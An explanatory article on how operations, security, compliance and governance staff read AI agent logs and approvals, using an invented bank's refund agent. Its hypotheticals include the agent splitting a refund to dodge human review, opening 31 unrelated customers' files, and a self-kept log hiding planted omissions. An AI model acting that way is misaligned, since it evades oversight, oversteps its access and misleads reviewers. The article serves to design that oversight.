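# Who reviews AI logs and approvals, and why: the oversight roles of operations, security, compliance and governance bodies

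## Logs, approvals and the people who review them

Organisations that give consequential work to an AI system usually keep a log of what it does and require a person's approval before certain steps. In a bank or a hospital, several departments read the same log and sign the same approvals for different reasons. Operations managers want the work done well and on time, security staff look for misuse, compliance staff check the work against the rules, and a governance committee above them decides what the system is allowed to do.

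High-risk AI is AI whose failure can seriously harm people's safety, rights or livelihood. (The EU's AI Act uses the same term for a legal category it defines itself.) A system's provider is the organisation that develops it and supplies it under its own name, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it. For example, a bank that uses a fraud model it bought is a deployer. A laboratory that builds a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, and uses it on its own code is both provider and deployer.

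Much of the recent concern is about agents, which are language models connected to tools, so they can send emails or move money as well as write text. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years and 21% reported a mature governance model for them. The companies assessed themselves, so the 21% is probably too high.

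### A bank that refunds card payments

The running example is an invented bank whose customers dispute 40,000 card payments a month, because a parcel never came, a shop charged twice, or they don't recognise the name on the statement. An AI agent handles all of these claims. It reads the complaint and the account history, decides whether the claim is valid, and pays refunds of up to £200 by itself. Above £200, it writes a recommendation, and the bank pays only if a person approves the refund. The bank calls this arrangement "a human in the loop" in its policy.

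### What a log contains

A log is the time-stamped record of what an AI system received, produced and did, and of what people did in response. Suppose a customer of the invented bank claims £340 for a table that never arrived. A decent log of the case would hold something like this:

| Field | Entry for the £340 claim | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Claim arrives 14:02:11; recommendation 14:02:40; reviewer opens it 14:30:52 and decides 14:31:05 | The order of events, and how long the person looked |
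| Input | Customer's message, card payment, courier's tracking page | What the agent had to go on |
| Model version | Version numbers of the model, its instructions and its tools | Whether a recent change explains the behaviour |
| Output | "Refund £340: goods not delivered" | What the agent recommended |
| Tool call | Refund command, £340, to the customer's card | What the software did, with amount and payee |
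| Identity and permissions | Agent's own account; may pay £200 alone, more with an approval | Whether the agent had the right to act |
| Human decision and reason | Reviewer 12 approves; reason: "as recommended" | Who decided, and on what ground |

Wang and colleagues call such records semi-structured. Software sets the identifiers and the order of steps, while the customer's words and the model's messages are free text. It is therefore easy to count how many refunds Reviewer 12 approved in an hour, but much harder to judge whether the reasons were good.

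A log also needs to record errors. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an explainer from the German engineering association, lists three triggers for a log entry in the draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970: routine operation, automated performance or safety checks, and interventions by people. Under the draft, an error entry should include the error code, the failed operation, any retries, the fallback and the escalation. At the bank, this would show that a refund command failed twice and went through on the third try, a pattern that can lead to a double payment.

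If someone rewrites the agent's instructions on a Tuesday, identical claims submitted on Monday and Wednesday may get different answers, and nobody can explain why without the version field. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed log design, goes further than version numbers by storing a hash of the agent program and of each tool it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes whenever the file does. The design also records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran. A reviewer needs both records to detect a bug that turns a proposed £34.00 into a payment of £340.

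Logs tend to record too little about identity and permissions. Wang and colleagues count a log as recording permissions only if it includes the scope or authorisation that decided whether the action could go ahead, so the agent's name alone is not enough. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, sets a minimum of seven items. These include the agent's identifier, the user or system it acts for, the tool, and the requested action together with the decision to allow or refuse it. A newer draft has already replaced that one, and Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found that the seven items in the replacement omit the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. This would be a serious gap for the bank, because an entry that reads "refund, allowed" could describe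 a payment of £210 or one of £21,000.

For the human decision, *Agent Flight Recorder* calls for recording the approver's identity, the time, and the prompt that the approver saw. The prompt is easy to forget, but it affects how far the approval can be relied on. Reviewer 12, for example, may have seen only the words "Refund £340: goods not delivered" and a green button. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, records the account under which the agent acts and the person who approved in separate fields. This is to support separation of duties, the rule that no one person may carry out all the steps of a sensitive process.

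Designers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log it in some detail, including the plans the agent rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately leaves it out. A rejected plan can be the earliest sign of trouble, but a written rationale is also text the model generated, and it may not match the process that produced the action.

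Recording everything also creates a risk, because a complete log may contain the whole task, retrieved personal data and details of access credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this makes the log a high-value target. The bank's log would show what its customers bought, where, and what they said about it, so a bank has good reason to give different people different parts of the log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes such a split for agents generally. Users would get the consequential steps, developers would get detailed traces and errors, and auditors would get policy versions, access rights and overrides. A person affected by an action would get that action, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the available remedy.

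### Four decisions that go by the name of approval

An approval is a recorded decision by an authorised person or body that lets something go ahead. The word covers at least four kinds of decision, and people can easily mistake a signature on one for consent to another.

Release sign-off approves an AI system, or a material change to it, for use. At the invented bank, this happened before the agent handled its first claim, and it should happen again when the provider releases a new model. A legal commentary on the website Mondaq lists changes in the model, data, purpose or level of autonomy as reasons to evaluate a system again. For a frontier laboratory, the equivalent is the decision to launch a model.

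Action approval concerns a single action that a running system proposes, like the £340 refund. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends such approvals at defined checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions. A refund above £200 is a modest case, because the bank could in principle take the money back, though its customers would be unhappy.

An exception to policy suspends a rule temporarily or for a group of cases. Suppose an airline collapses and 6,000 ticket holders file claims in a week, most for more than £200. The head of disputes asks to let the agent pay up to £500 by itself, for that airline only, until the end of the month. A single approval would then let the agent pay thousands of refunds that nobody reviews individually.

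An override replaces the system's output with a person's decision. For example, the agent turns down a £90 claim because the courier's page shows a delivery, but a member of staff phones the customer, learns that the parcel went to the wrong flat, and pays the claim. The claim is below £200 and needs no action approval, so the override is recorded only if the log has a field for it.

The practical difference is how much a single approval covers. According to Mondaq's commentary, someone who approves an agent's objective at the start may not have approved the data it consults, the tools it calls or the payments it makes along the way. As a middle course, a person in Zhao's worked example can approve several documents for one recipient at once, and each document counts as approved because the approval names it.

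### The functions, and the three lines model

At the bank, the operations manager runs the disputes department and is responsible for its daily results, including the agent's backlog and mistakes. The reviewers who decide refunds above £200 work for her. The security officer protects systems and data from misuse and unauthorised access. Compliance staff check that the bank follows the law, regulations and its own policy. The governance committee, a standing body with members from several functions, sets the limits for AI use and decides the most consequential cases. It set the £200 threshold and would decide on the airline exception. Internal audit examines whether these arrangements work but takes no part in running them.

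Hospitals have similar oversight roles under other names. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. Radiologists or emergency doctors use the tool on the patient in front of them, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer monitors the tool's performance for drift. The paper sorts oversight by what it acts on. Real-time oversight corrects or stops a single output, systemic oversight looks at many cases together and leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. At the bank, Reviewer 12 does real-time oversight. She can't easily notice that the agent has begun to refuse more claims from one part of the country, because she sees one claim at a time and never sees the small ones.

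The usual way to divide these roles is the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which published a new version on 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*). The first line is management, which "owns and manages risks" (quoted in Marks, *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*) and designs and operates the controls. The second line supplies specialist expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance on both and takes on no management responsibility. Internal audit reports its findings to the board, which helps it raise problems without undue influence (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

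Most of the bank's people fit the model, with the operations manager and her reviewers in the first line and the compliance function in the second. The security officer is harder to place because information security runs controls of its own, such as access rights, and also monitors and challenges other people's. Marks asks whether it sits in both lines, and he doubts more broadly that the new definitions still separate much. The governance committee has no single place in the model either, because its members come from several functions. How strictly an organisation must separate the lines depends on its sector. The Chartered IIA's *Explained*, written for the 2020 version of the model, notes that small organisations may blend the first two lines, whereas regulators in financial services require a clear division.

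### Which human, in which loop

The bank's phrase "a human in the loop" describes only part of its oversight. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) separates three arrangements that often share that name. A human in the loop takes part in the decision. A human on the loop supervises a system that works independently and steps in when something looks wrong. A human in command keeps ultimate authority over the system. The bank has all three. Reviewer 12 is in the loop for refunds above £200. For smaller refunds, someone is on the loop at best, and only if the operations manager actually watches the figures. The governance committee is in command. If one claim in ten exceeds £200, a human is in the loop for 4,000 of the 40,000 monthly cases.

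Even for those 4,000, the phrase doesn't specify who the human is, what they see or what they can stop. The policy would be equally true if the reviewer were an experienced disputes handler or a contractor in his first week, and if they saw the courier's tracking page or only the agent's one-line summary of it. Reviewer 12 can reject one refund, but if she notices the agent repeatedly approving the same forged receipt, it is unclear whether she can switch it off or can only email the operations manager and go on to the next case.

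Reviewers also need enough time. Four thousand approvals a month is about 190 per working day, so a single reviewer on a seven-hour day would have a little over two minutes for each. Mondaq's commentary makes the general point that review by someone who must clear several hundred items by the end of the day is a different control from review by someone with the time and backing to disagree, even if both have the same reject button. Gaube and colleagues argue that intervening requires both the understanding to recognize a problem and the power to act on it. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

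### Stated control, working control, evidence

A control is any measure meant to prevent a bad outcome, detect it or limit the damage. The commentary on Mondaq distinguishes three things that organisations tend to group together as "controls". The stated control is what the policy or contract promises. The operating control is the mechanism that carries out the promise. The evidence is the record showing that the mechanism worked in a given case or period. The commentary notes that auditors have long made this distinction for other kinds of control.

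The bank's stated control is that a person approves every refund above £200. The working control is a payment system that refuses larger sums without an approval, plus reviewers with enough information, time and authority to say no. The log holds the evidence that this control operated. Any of the three can be missing while the others look fine. The agent might pay a £360 claim as two refunds of £180, so that no person sees the case even though the policy is in place and the software works as built. Reviewers might do careful work by telephone and record none of it. Or the log might be complete but the review inadequate, as when Reviewer 12 opened the £340 claim, approved it thirteen seconds later and typed "as recommended".

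Zhao explains how to check such a promise against records. Before anyone opens the log, the claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. In his invented teaching example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The firm's policy requires a permission from its authorisation server, the separate system that issues permissions. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server has no matching permission. If the server's records for the period are complete, that one email is enough to contradict the firm's claim, despite the click. Under the IETF draft, too, an on-screen confirmation does not by itself amount to authorisation.

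Showing that such a claim is true takes far more, because every action in the period has to be accounted for, so it matters who writes the log. By default, the agent's own software does. Digital signatures and chained hashes can expose later changes to the entries, but they can't reveal an action that was never logged. In Zhao's example, the signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the mail gateway, run by another team, shows four. He also reports a recent experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

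The bank can also check the agent's log against its payment ledger, which records every refund and which the agent can write to only by paying. An auditor can match the ledger and the log in both directions, then look for an approval behind each payment above £200. If the approval record is complete, a payment above £200 with no approval contradicts the bank's claim. If part of the approval record has been lost, the verdict on the payments it covered is what Zhao calls undecidable, and the loss is a separate finding. The refund split into two payments of £180 would pass this test unless both the policy and the auditor count refunds per claim. The records for the £340 table would all match, but they wouldn't show whether Reviewer 12 had looked at the courier's page.

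## What operations, security, compliance and governance bodies each look for

The operations manager reads the agent's log to see whether customers got the right decision and how long they waited for it. The security officer looks for access that the agent, or somebody using its account, should not have had. Compliance staff check whether the bank could defend its treatment of a customer to that customer or to a regulator. The governance committee rarely opens the log. Its members use figures that others have drawn from it to decide whether the bank should keep using the agent under the current terms.

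Different questions require different log fields, so a reviewer has to settle the question before choosing what to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) makes the purpose of the analysis its first step. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives an example from benchmark testing. A researcher studying what an agent can do may need only the record of its steps, but to establish that the agent gamed the test, the researcher also needs the full instructions and constraints. At the bank, a reviewer can judge a refund from the claim and the card statement, but needs the agent's permissions and approved purpose to judge whether it should have opened a particular file.

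The table shows how the invented bank divides the work. Other organisations will divide it differently, especially in who may stop what.

| Function | Question | What it needs from the log | How often it looks | What it may stop | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Did the customer get the right decision in time? | Input, output, amount, version, human decision, times | Hourly for queues, daily for errors and overrides | A refund not yet paid; the agent's work on disputes | Improper access that did no visible harm |
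| Security | Did anyone use access they should not have? | Identity, permissions, tool calls, files opened, destinations, integrity checks | Constantly, through alerts; monthly for access rights | The agent's credentials, one tool or one data source | Wrong decisions within proper access |
| Compliance | Can the bank justify how it treated this person, and this group? | Reasons, data used, policy version, complaints | Monthly, and after a serious complaint | One type of decision | Bad decisions with tidy paperwork |
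| Governance committee | Does the system still fit the purpose and limits we approved? | Trends, exceptions, incidents, version changes | Quarterly, and after a serious incident | All or part of the use | Whatever the averages hide |

### Operations

An operations manager most wants to know the error rate, the share of claims that the agent decided wrongly, but the log doesn't contain it. The log records that the agent refused a claim, but somebody has to work out afterwards that the refusal was a mistake, from a complaint, a reopened claim or a second look at the case. Complaints give a skewed picture because customers who receive £80 they weren't owed seldom complain, and some of those who wrongly get nothing give up.

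The override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject or change, is much easier to compute. If the bank's reviewers reject 40 of the month's 4,000 recommendations, the rate is 1%. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* warns that a low rate may signal rubber-stamping, and that short response times may signal fatigue or automation bias, the tendency to check an automated system's output too little. But a very good agent would also produce a low rate, so it helps to look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, as IMDA suggests. Suppose most reviewers take a minute and a half and reject one recommendation in 80, while Reviewer 12 takes thirteen seconds and has rejected nothing all month. The agent's quality can't explain the difference, because all the reviewers draw from the same queue.

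Drift is a gradual change in how a system performs, often because an unchanged model is handling different cases. If the agent refused 12% of claims in March and 16% in June, the version field will show whether anyone altered the agent in between. If nobody did, the manager has to look at the claims, and may find that a courier redesigned its tracking page and the agent now misreads it.

A growing queue also puts pressure on reviewers. If 190 recommendations arrive each working day and reviewers clear 170, the backlog passes 400 within a month, and the quickest way to clear it is to approve faster. Reviewers see the backlog every morning but not the mistakes. Software developers seem to face similar pressure. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners supervise AI assistants, 40.2% of survey respondents reported letting agents run with little active monitoring,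 and one interviewee said that following an agent too closely can defeat the purpose of having one. The percentage can't be applied to disputes departments, but reviewers there probably have the same motive.

How often operations should review an agent's work depends on how easily it can undo a mistake. IMDA describes Dayos, a Singapore company whose agent resolves 60% of its internal IT tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. A designated reviewer checks a cross-section of these tickets in biweekly audits, which is often enough because every action the agent takes on them is reversible. A bank whose agent sends money to other people's cards needs to check its figures daily.

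### Security

The security officer first looks at the account the agent uses. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and that the organisation record whether the agent acted independently or on a particular user's behalf. If the bank's agent signed in through an account shared by the whole disputes team, the officer could not tell from the account alone whether the agent, an employee or a thief had opened 300 files overnight.

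Most monitoring is automatic. IMDA's examples of events that should raise an alert include attempted unauthorised access and repeated failed tool calls. It also treats an agent accessing a system outside its scope of work as atypical behaviour that may need human approval. For data leaving the bank, the useful fields are the destination and the amount. An agent asking a courier about a parcel needs to send a tracking number, so a message containing the customer's entire account history should stand out by its size alone.

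For each action, the officer also needs details that agent logs tend to leave out. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, which publishes software security standards, that audit logs capture the parameters of security-critical actions. With those parameters, he can tell a refund to the customer's own card from one to a card that somebody added to the account ten minutes earlier.

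He also checks the log for tampering by looking for missing sequence numbers and broken hashes, and by comparing it with the customer database's own record of file openings.

These security checks only detect an agent crossing a boundary. If its permissions are too wide, it can browse the customer database without triggering an alert. The checks also miss a wrongly refused £90 claim, because the agent used the correct account, tool and file.

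The officer's strongest remedy is to revoke the agent's credentials, but that stops all its work, including on about 1,900 new claims per working day, so he will hesitate to do it on suspicion alone. He and the operations manager should agree beforehand on narrower restrictions, such as letting the agent read claims and write recommendations but not make payments.

### Compliance

Compliance staff care about groups of customers as well as single cases. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, published examples of good and poor AI practice on 19 October 2026. According to *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, examples of good practice are testing outcomes across customer groups, including vulnerable customers, and monitoring live outcomes for emerging issues.

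Suppose that 2,000 of the bank's monthly claims come from customers over 75, and that the agent refuses 21% of these and 12% of all other claims. The compliance officer couldn't see this gap in any single log entry. The gap doesn't prove unfair treatment, since older customers may bring different kinds of claim, so she should compare claims of the same kind, such as those for undelivered parcels. If the gap remains, she reads individual cases, and might find that older customers tend to phone and that the call transcripts leave out the order number the agent looks for. The comparison requires customers' ages, which she would have to get from the customer records if the agent's log doesn't include them.

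The compliance officer also looks for vulnerable customers the agent failed to flag. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm that kept a live list of vulnerability signals, which its chatbot used to identify consumers who might need a human adviser. At the bank, such a signal could be a widow's message that she doesn't recognise the subscriptions on her late husband's card. Lewis Silkin notes that the FCA warns against relying too heavily on language models to spot vulnerability without testing and safeguards, so the compliance officer has to review cases the agent didn't mark as vulnerable as well as those it did.

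The rest of her work is closer to traditional compliance. She checks that the bank had a legal basis for each use of personal data, and that the reason the bank gave a customer matches the one in the log. She also checks for missing records. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms lacked a formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, and that the FCA found gaps in auditability and documentation as a result.

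A compliance officer's powers vary widely between organisations. Gaube and colleagues imagine a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to require that a model be retrained, and the invented bank lets its compliance team suspend a type of decision, such as refusals of claims made by phone. In other organisations, compliance staff can only advise and escalate.

Reviewers seem to lack skill more often than authority, judging by the banks and insurers that the Bank of England consulted. In its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants described second-line risk functions as cautious about AI, partly because they lacked AI expertise. Several wanted less effort spent on a model's inner workings and more on testing and monitoring what whole systems do. A compliance officer who can't follow a tool call is likely to check only that the reason field is filled in, so an entry like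 "as recommended" would pass.

### The governance committee

The committee checks whether the agent still does the job the committee approved, within the limits it set. The agent's work can move outside that approval without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the committee approved the agent to decide claims about undelivered parcels and double charges. A year later, 15% of the claims are about cancelled subscriptions, because customers started sending them and the agent started deciding them. The airline exception may also still be in force months later, because nobody was assigned to end it.

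The Paypers reports that some firms failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. Its *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* says the FCA expects firms using agents to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, the risks they create, and the controls those risks require in normal conditions and under stress. A committee can turn these expectations into an agenda fairly directly. It needs the share of claims the agent now settles alone, the incidents since the last meeting, the open exceptions with their end dates, and some evidence that the bank could cope if the agent had to be switched off for a week.

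A committee's interventions are broad and slow. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, the Radiology Governance Committee limits an AI tool to certain patient groups, while the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions, informs the digital health team and reports the problem to the vendor. The bank also needs somebody who can stop the harm immediately and a committee that later decides the permanent limits.

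### A correct refund with 31 extra files

At 09:12:05 one Monday, a customer of the invented bank complains that a restaurant charged her twice. The agent opens her card statement and finds two payments of £64, four minutes apart. It then searches all customers' accounts for the restaurant's name and opens the files of 31 other people who have eaten there. At 09:12:42 it pays her £64 and closes the claim with the reason "duplicate charge". The refund is correct. No person sees the case, because the amount is below £200.

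The operations manager would rightly count this as a success by her measures, because the customer got her money in 37 seconds. If the manager noticed the search, she might approve of it, since a conscientious human handler could well wonder whether the restaurant had overcharged other customers.

The security officer finds that the agent's account opened 31 files in about twenty seconds. No alert went off, because the account has permission to read every customer's card payments. Somebody gave it that access so the agent could handle any claim. He checks whether the restaurant's web page or the customer's message contained hidden instructions to the agent, an attack called prompt injection, and whether any data left the bank. He finds neither. He concludes that the permission is too wide and wants to restrict the agent to the claimant's own file.

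The compliance officer is less concerned with the refund than with the thirty-one people whose spending was examined though they had made no claim. She needs to know the legal basis for examining it, what the agent saw, and whether the bank has to notify anyone. What the agent saw matters because one of those files may show payments to a fertility clinic. The governance committee, if it hears of the case, has to decide whether the use it approved includes searching across customers. If it concludes that the bank wants to detect restaurants that charge twice, it should approve this as a separate use, with its own permissions and safeguards.

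These conclusions are all correct, but someone has to combine them to see how large the problem is. Suppose an analyst takes the access pattern from the security officer's finding and searches the month's records for it. She finds 600 claims in which the agent did the same thing, opening 31 files each time, or 18,600 in total. She then adds the version field from the operations data and sees that all 600 came after a change to the agent's instructions, which now tell it to "look for supporting evidence". The fault therefore began with that change and was caused by it. Compliance can use the list of claims to identify the people whose files the agent opened.

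Agent logs are useful because, as Wang and colleagues observe, they capture intermediate decisions and tool use that the final output often doesn't show. But the refund is recorded in the payment ledger, the file openings in the database's access log and the instructions in a version archive. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) criticises designs in which each layer writes its own log, because no single record then captures the full decision. It also argues that adding a compliance tag to an ordinary log doesn't make it audit evidence, since developers write such logs for debugging and nothing guarantees that they are complete. At a minimum, the bank can put the same claim number in the ledger, the access log and the archive.

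It also needs to name the person who combines the findings. The operations manager is the best candidate, because she owns the process and can have the instructions changed. But she has an interest in making the incident look small, so security and compliance should enter their findings in the same incident record, in fields she can read but not edit.

### A wrong refund with clean access

In the opposite case, another customer says a restaurant charged him twice. The agent opens only his file, finds two payments of £64 four minutes apart, and refunds one. But the customer had paid for his own meal and then for a friend's, so the bank owed him nothing.

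Security has nothing to report because the agent used its own account, stayed within its permissions and sent no data anywhere it shouldn't. Compliance sees a complete record with a plausible reason for the refund. The operations manager will learn of the mistake only if the restaurant contests the refund or somebody rechecks the claim. A single £64 error is too small for the governance committee to review.

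She may still find a pattern. If the bank gets 6,000 double-charge claims a month and the agent wrongly pays 3% of them, at a similar amount each, that comes to 180 refunds and about £11,500 a month. The cause would be a crude test that counts two equal payments close together as one payment taken twice. She can fix it by having the agent ask for the receipt.

She should talk to the security officer first, though. A customer who discovers the test can pay for two meals separately, claim that one was a duplicate, and keep eating at half price. These claims come through the ordinary claim form, so nothing unusual appears in the access log. The security officer would look for accounts with several such claims, but he has no reason to start until operations tells him that the refunds were wrong. Once the pattern is known, compliance would also look into it, because the restaurant may have lost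 money by accepting a false reason for a refund.

### What governance frameworks leave open

Published frameworks cover only parts of this division of labour. In *Toward Identifying Role-Aligned AI Governance Needs in Mixed-Trust Environments*, Shrestha, Harrell and colleagues reviewed 18 governance sources, including frameworks, standards and earlier reviews. They sorted each recommendation by the role it addressed: governance leaders, engineers, or operators together with system administrators. For each role, they distinguished explicit assignments, unstated assumptions and matters left unspecified. They focused particularly on "mixed-trust" settings, where access restrictions keep any one role from seeing all the evidence.

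The sources' explicit assignments are reasonable. Governance leaders set policy and accountability structures, engineers build and document the controls, and operators monitor the system in use. But the sources assume that each group has the access and authority to do its part. For example, they expect operators to detect anomalies even where operators can't see how the system works. The sources also mostly don't explain how evidence should pass between these groups. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, doesn't specify what evidence decision-makers should require from engineers and operators before they accept a risk or declare a system ready. The sources also don't make clear who should produce, interpret and use operational evidence such as logs.

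The paper cites two earlier reviews with similar findings. In one, only five of 61 studies of responsible AI governance explicitly addressed who does what, when and how. The other covered more than 220 responsible-AI tools and found that most served designers and developers, with little for governing bodies, deployers or users.

Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that they used a small set of sources and that their analysis is conceptual and was not tested in a working organisation. Their three roles also fit the bank only loosely, because security and compliance have no category of their own. Shrestha and colleagues assign access management to operators and the evidence requirements for compliance to governance leaders. IMDA's illustration of responsibilities divides people into decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, so it includes security but not compliance.

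The FCA's findings suggest that the gap has practical effects. According to National Law Review, some firms deployed AI tools before setting up governance, and when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions. By contrast, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) lists clearly defined escalation triggers and multidisciplinary governance as common features of firms that use AI responsibly.

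### What reaches the committee

The governance committee sees a one-page summary of the bank's 40,000 claims. Operations analysts turn events into daily counts, security and compliance add incidents and complaints, and the committee's secretary picks a dozen figures for the page. It might show that 2% of decisions were wrong, reviewers overrode 1% of recommendations, the median claim took 29 seconds and there were no security incidents.

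The first figure, 2% of 40,000, is 800 wrong decisions. If 200 of them fell on the 2,000 claimants over 75, the error rate for that group would be 10%, compared with 1.6% for the other 38,000. The page would look the same if the errors were spread evenly. The "no security incidents" line could also be accurate but unhelpful in the month when the agent opened 18,600 unrelated files, because the bank counts an incident only when the system refuses an access, and it refused none.

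Summaries also drop the qualifications attached to the evidence. Shrestha and colleagues describe a tool that one part of an organisation validates and another uses under different access restrictions. Notes on the tool's known limitations don't carry over to the second group. Leaders then approve its continued use based on summaries that omit the risk mitigations recorded where it was built. Each group's evidence looks adequate by itself, but nobody could reconstruct the decision from start to finish.

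Sending the committee the raw log would not help. In a two-hour meeting, its members would have less than a fifth of a second to read each claim, and they would not know the error rate among older customers until someone calculated it.

The committee can demand a better page. It should break down error rates by type of claim and customer group, with the number of cases beside each percentage. It should also give an end date for every open exception and a count of similar cases for every incident. A few complete records, with names removed, would let members see what a "correct" refund consists of. A line on what the bank doesn't measure would also be useful, though I suspect few secretaries would volunteer one.

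Some events shouldn't wait for the page. The bank could require that any access to unrelated customers' files be reported to the committee's chair within a day, whether or not the refund was right. This would also help prepare the bank for the FCA's requirements. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Because a near-miss causes no harm, it barely shows up in figures about outcomes.

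### Who may read the raw log

The record of the £64 refund may now contain details of 32 people's finances, which anyone investigating it could read. The bank would repeat the agent's mistake with human readers if it gave all four functions the full log.

IMDA's rule of thumb for agents is that a user should not be able to give an agent more access than the user has. By the same reasoning, nobody should be able to learn from a log what they have no right to look up directly. For example, a disputes handler who is not allowed to browse her neighbour's account should not be able to find his purchases in the agent's history.

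Reviewers need the complete record of the claim they are reviewing. The operations manager needs figures, and the full record when somebody disputes a case. The security officer can do most of his work with account names, file numbers, times, volumes and destinations. He didn't have to read any files to establish that the agent had opened 31 unrelated ones. Compliance staff need the contents when they handle a complaint or a suspected breach, because exposing an address is very different from exposing a payment to a clinic. To compare groups, they need age bands and outcomes but not names. Committee members can work from cases with the names removed. Internal auditors may need everything during an audit. Anyone who opens a full record should have to enter a reason, and the bank should log that too.

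The bank can reduce the amount of sensitive data it has to protect by replacing names and account numbers with codes and keeping the key in a separate system. IMDA describes a stricter design at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company with a payroll agent. The company keeps employees' ID numbers, salaries and bank details in a protected computing environment and never sends them to the agent, so they can't leak through the agent's log. The refund agent couldn't use quite the same design, because it has to read card payments to decide a claim, but it doesn't need the customer's name or full card number.

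Codes in place of names make an investigator's work harder. An investigator who sees 31 codes can't tell that all of them belong to employees of the bank, or to people at the same address. Shrestha and colleagues describe the general form of this problem, in which operators produce logs they can't fully interpret while governance leaders request evidence they can't directly access. The bank therefore needs a person who holds the key to the codes, can use it quickly for a stated reason, and can be reached by phone at night.

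### Could one well-trained team do all of this?

There is a decent case for a single team. Each function had only part of the evidence on the 31 files, while a single team would have had the claim, the access log and the privacy rules together. Gaube and colleagues warn that monitoring suffers when the relevant signals are fragmented across systems. They also treat the positions in their framework as roles that one person may combine. The Bank of England heard that people who understand both agents and regulation are scarce, which is an argument for putting them in one team.

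Extra oversight functions can also drive staff to avoid the process. Akira Bell, who is both chief information officer and chief information security officer at the research firm Mathematica, told a panel covered in TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* that people there had come to see governance as the obstacle, and that she worried about how they got around it. Work that people do outside the approved system doesn't appear in its log, so adding reviewers of that log won't reveal it.

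For a small organisation whose AI only drafts or recommends, the objection holds. An accountancy firm of 25 people might use a tool that drafts 600 client letters a month, each of which an accountant reads and sends. One trained person could check the drafts, the files the tool opened and the use of client data in a few afternoons, and an outsider could review the arrangement occasionally. Regulators seem to accept this. The FCA's publication has separate sections for smaller firms, and Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) suggests that a firm with limited AI autonomy and extensive human involvement may find parts of the guidance less relevant. The firm would still have to explain who oversees the AI day to day and who is ultimately accountable.

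Many firms may be more like the accountants than the invented bank. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, summarised in Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to do things like initiate payments. Ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those the firms considered most material. Legal 500 cautions that the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe the participants, not the whole sector.

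At the invented bank, a single team would have problems that training can't solve. Security alerts need an answer at any hour, while a comparison between age groups takes weeks and has no deadline. A team with one manager and one budget will do the urgent job first and keep postponing the comparison until a newspaper or a regulator does it instead. The work also requires a wider range of knowledge than most people have. Someone who can recognise prompt injection in a tool call may not know how a bereaved customer is likely to phrase a complaint. A hospital that uses AI on head scans has the same difficulty with radiology and network security, and a frontier laboratory has it in almost every area of its work.

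The bank could still have a joint team read the logs while separate teams make the decisions. PwC Singapore does something similar for an application that drafts internal reports, according to IMDA. A technology risk team helps assess technology, security and compliance risks together. The owner of the use case remains accountable for it, a separate unit builds and monitors the application, and specialists approve the text. A joint team at the bank could have connected the refund, the 31 files and the new instructions in a morning. Cutting off the agent's access would have slowed the disputes department, which is a reason not to leave that decision to the department's manager alone.

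## Why the reviewers are kept separate

The operations manager at the invented bank knows more about the refund agent than anyone else there, and she also gains the most when it looks good. Organisations have several ways to keep someone like her from being the only judge of her own system. These arrangements have similar names but prevent different failures, and a bank can have any one of them without the others.

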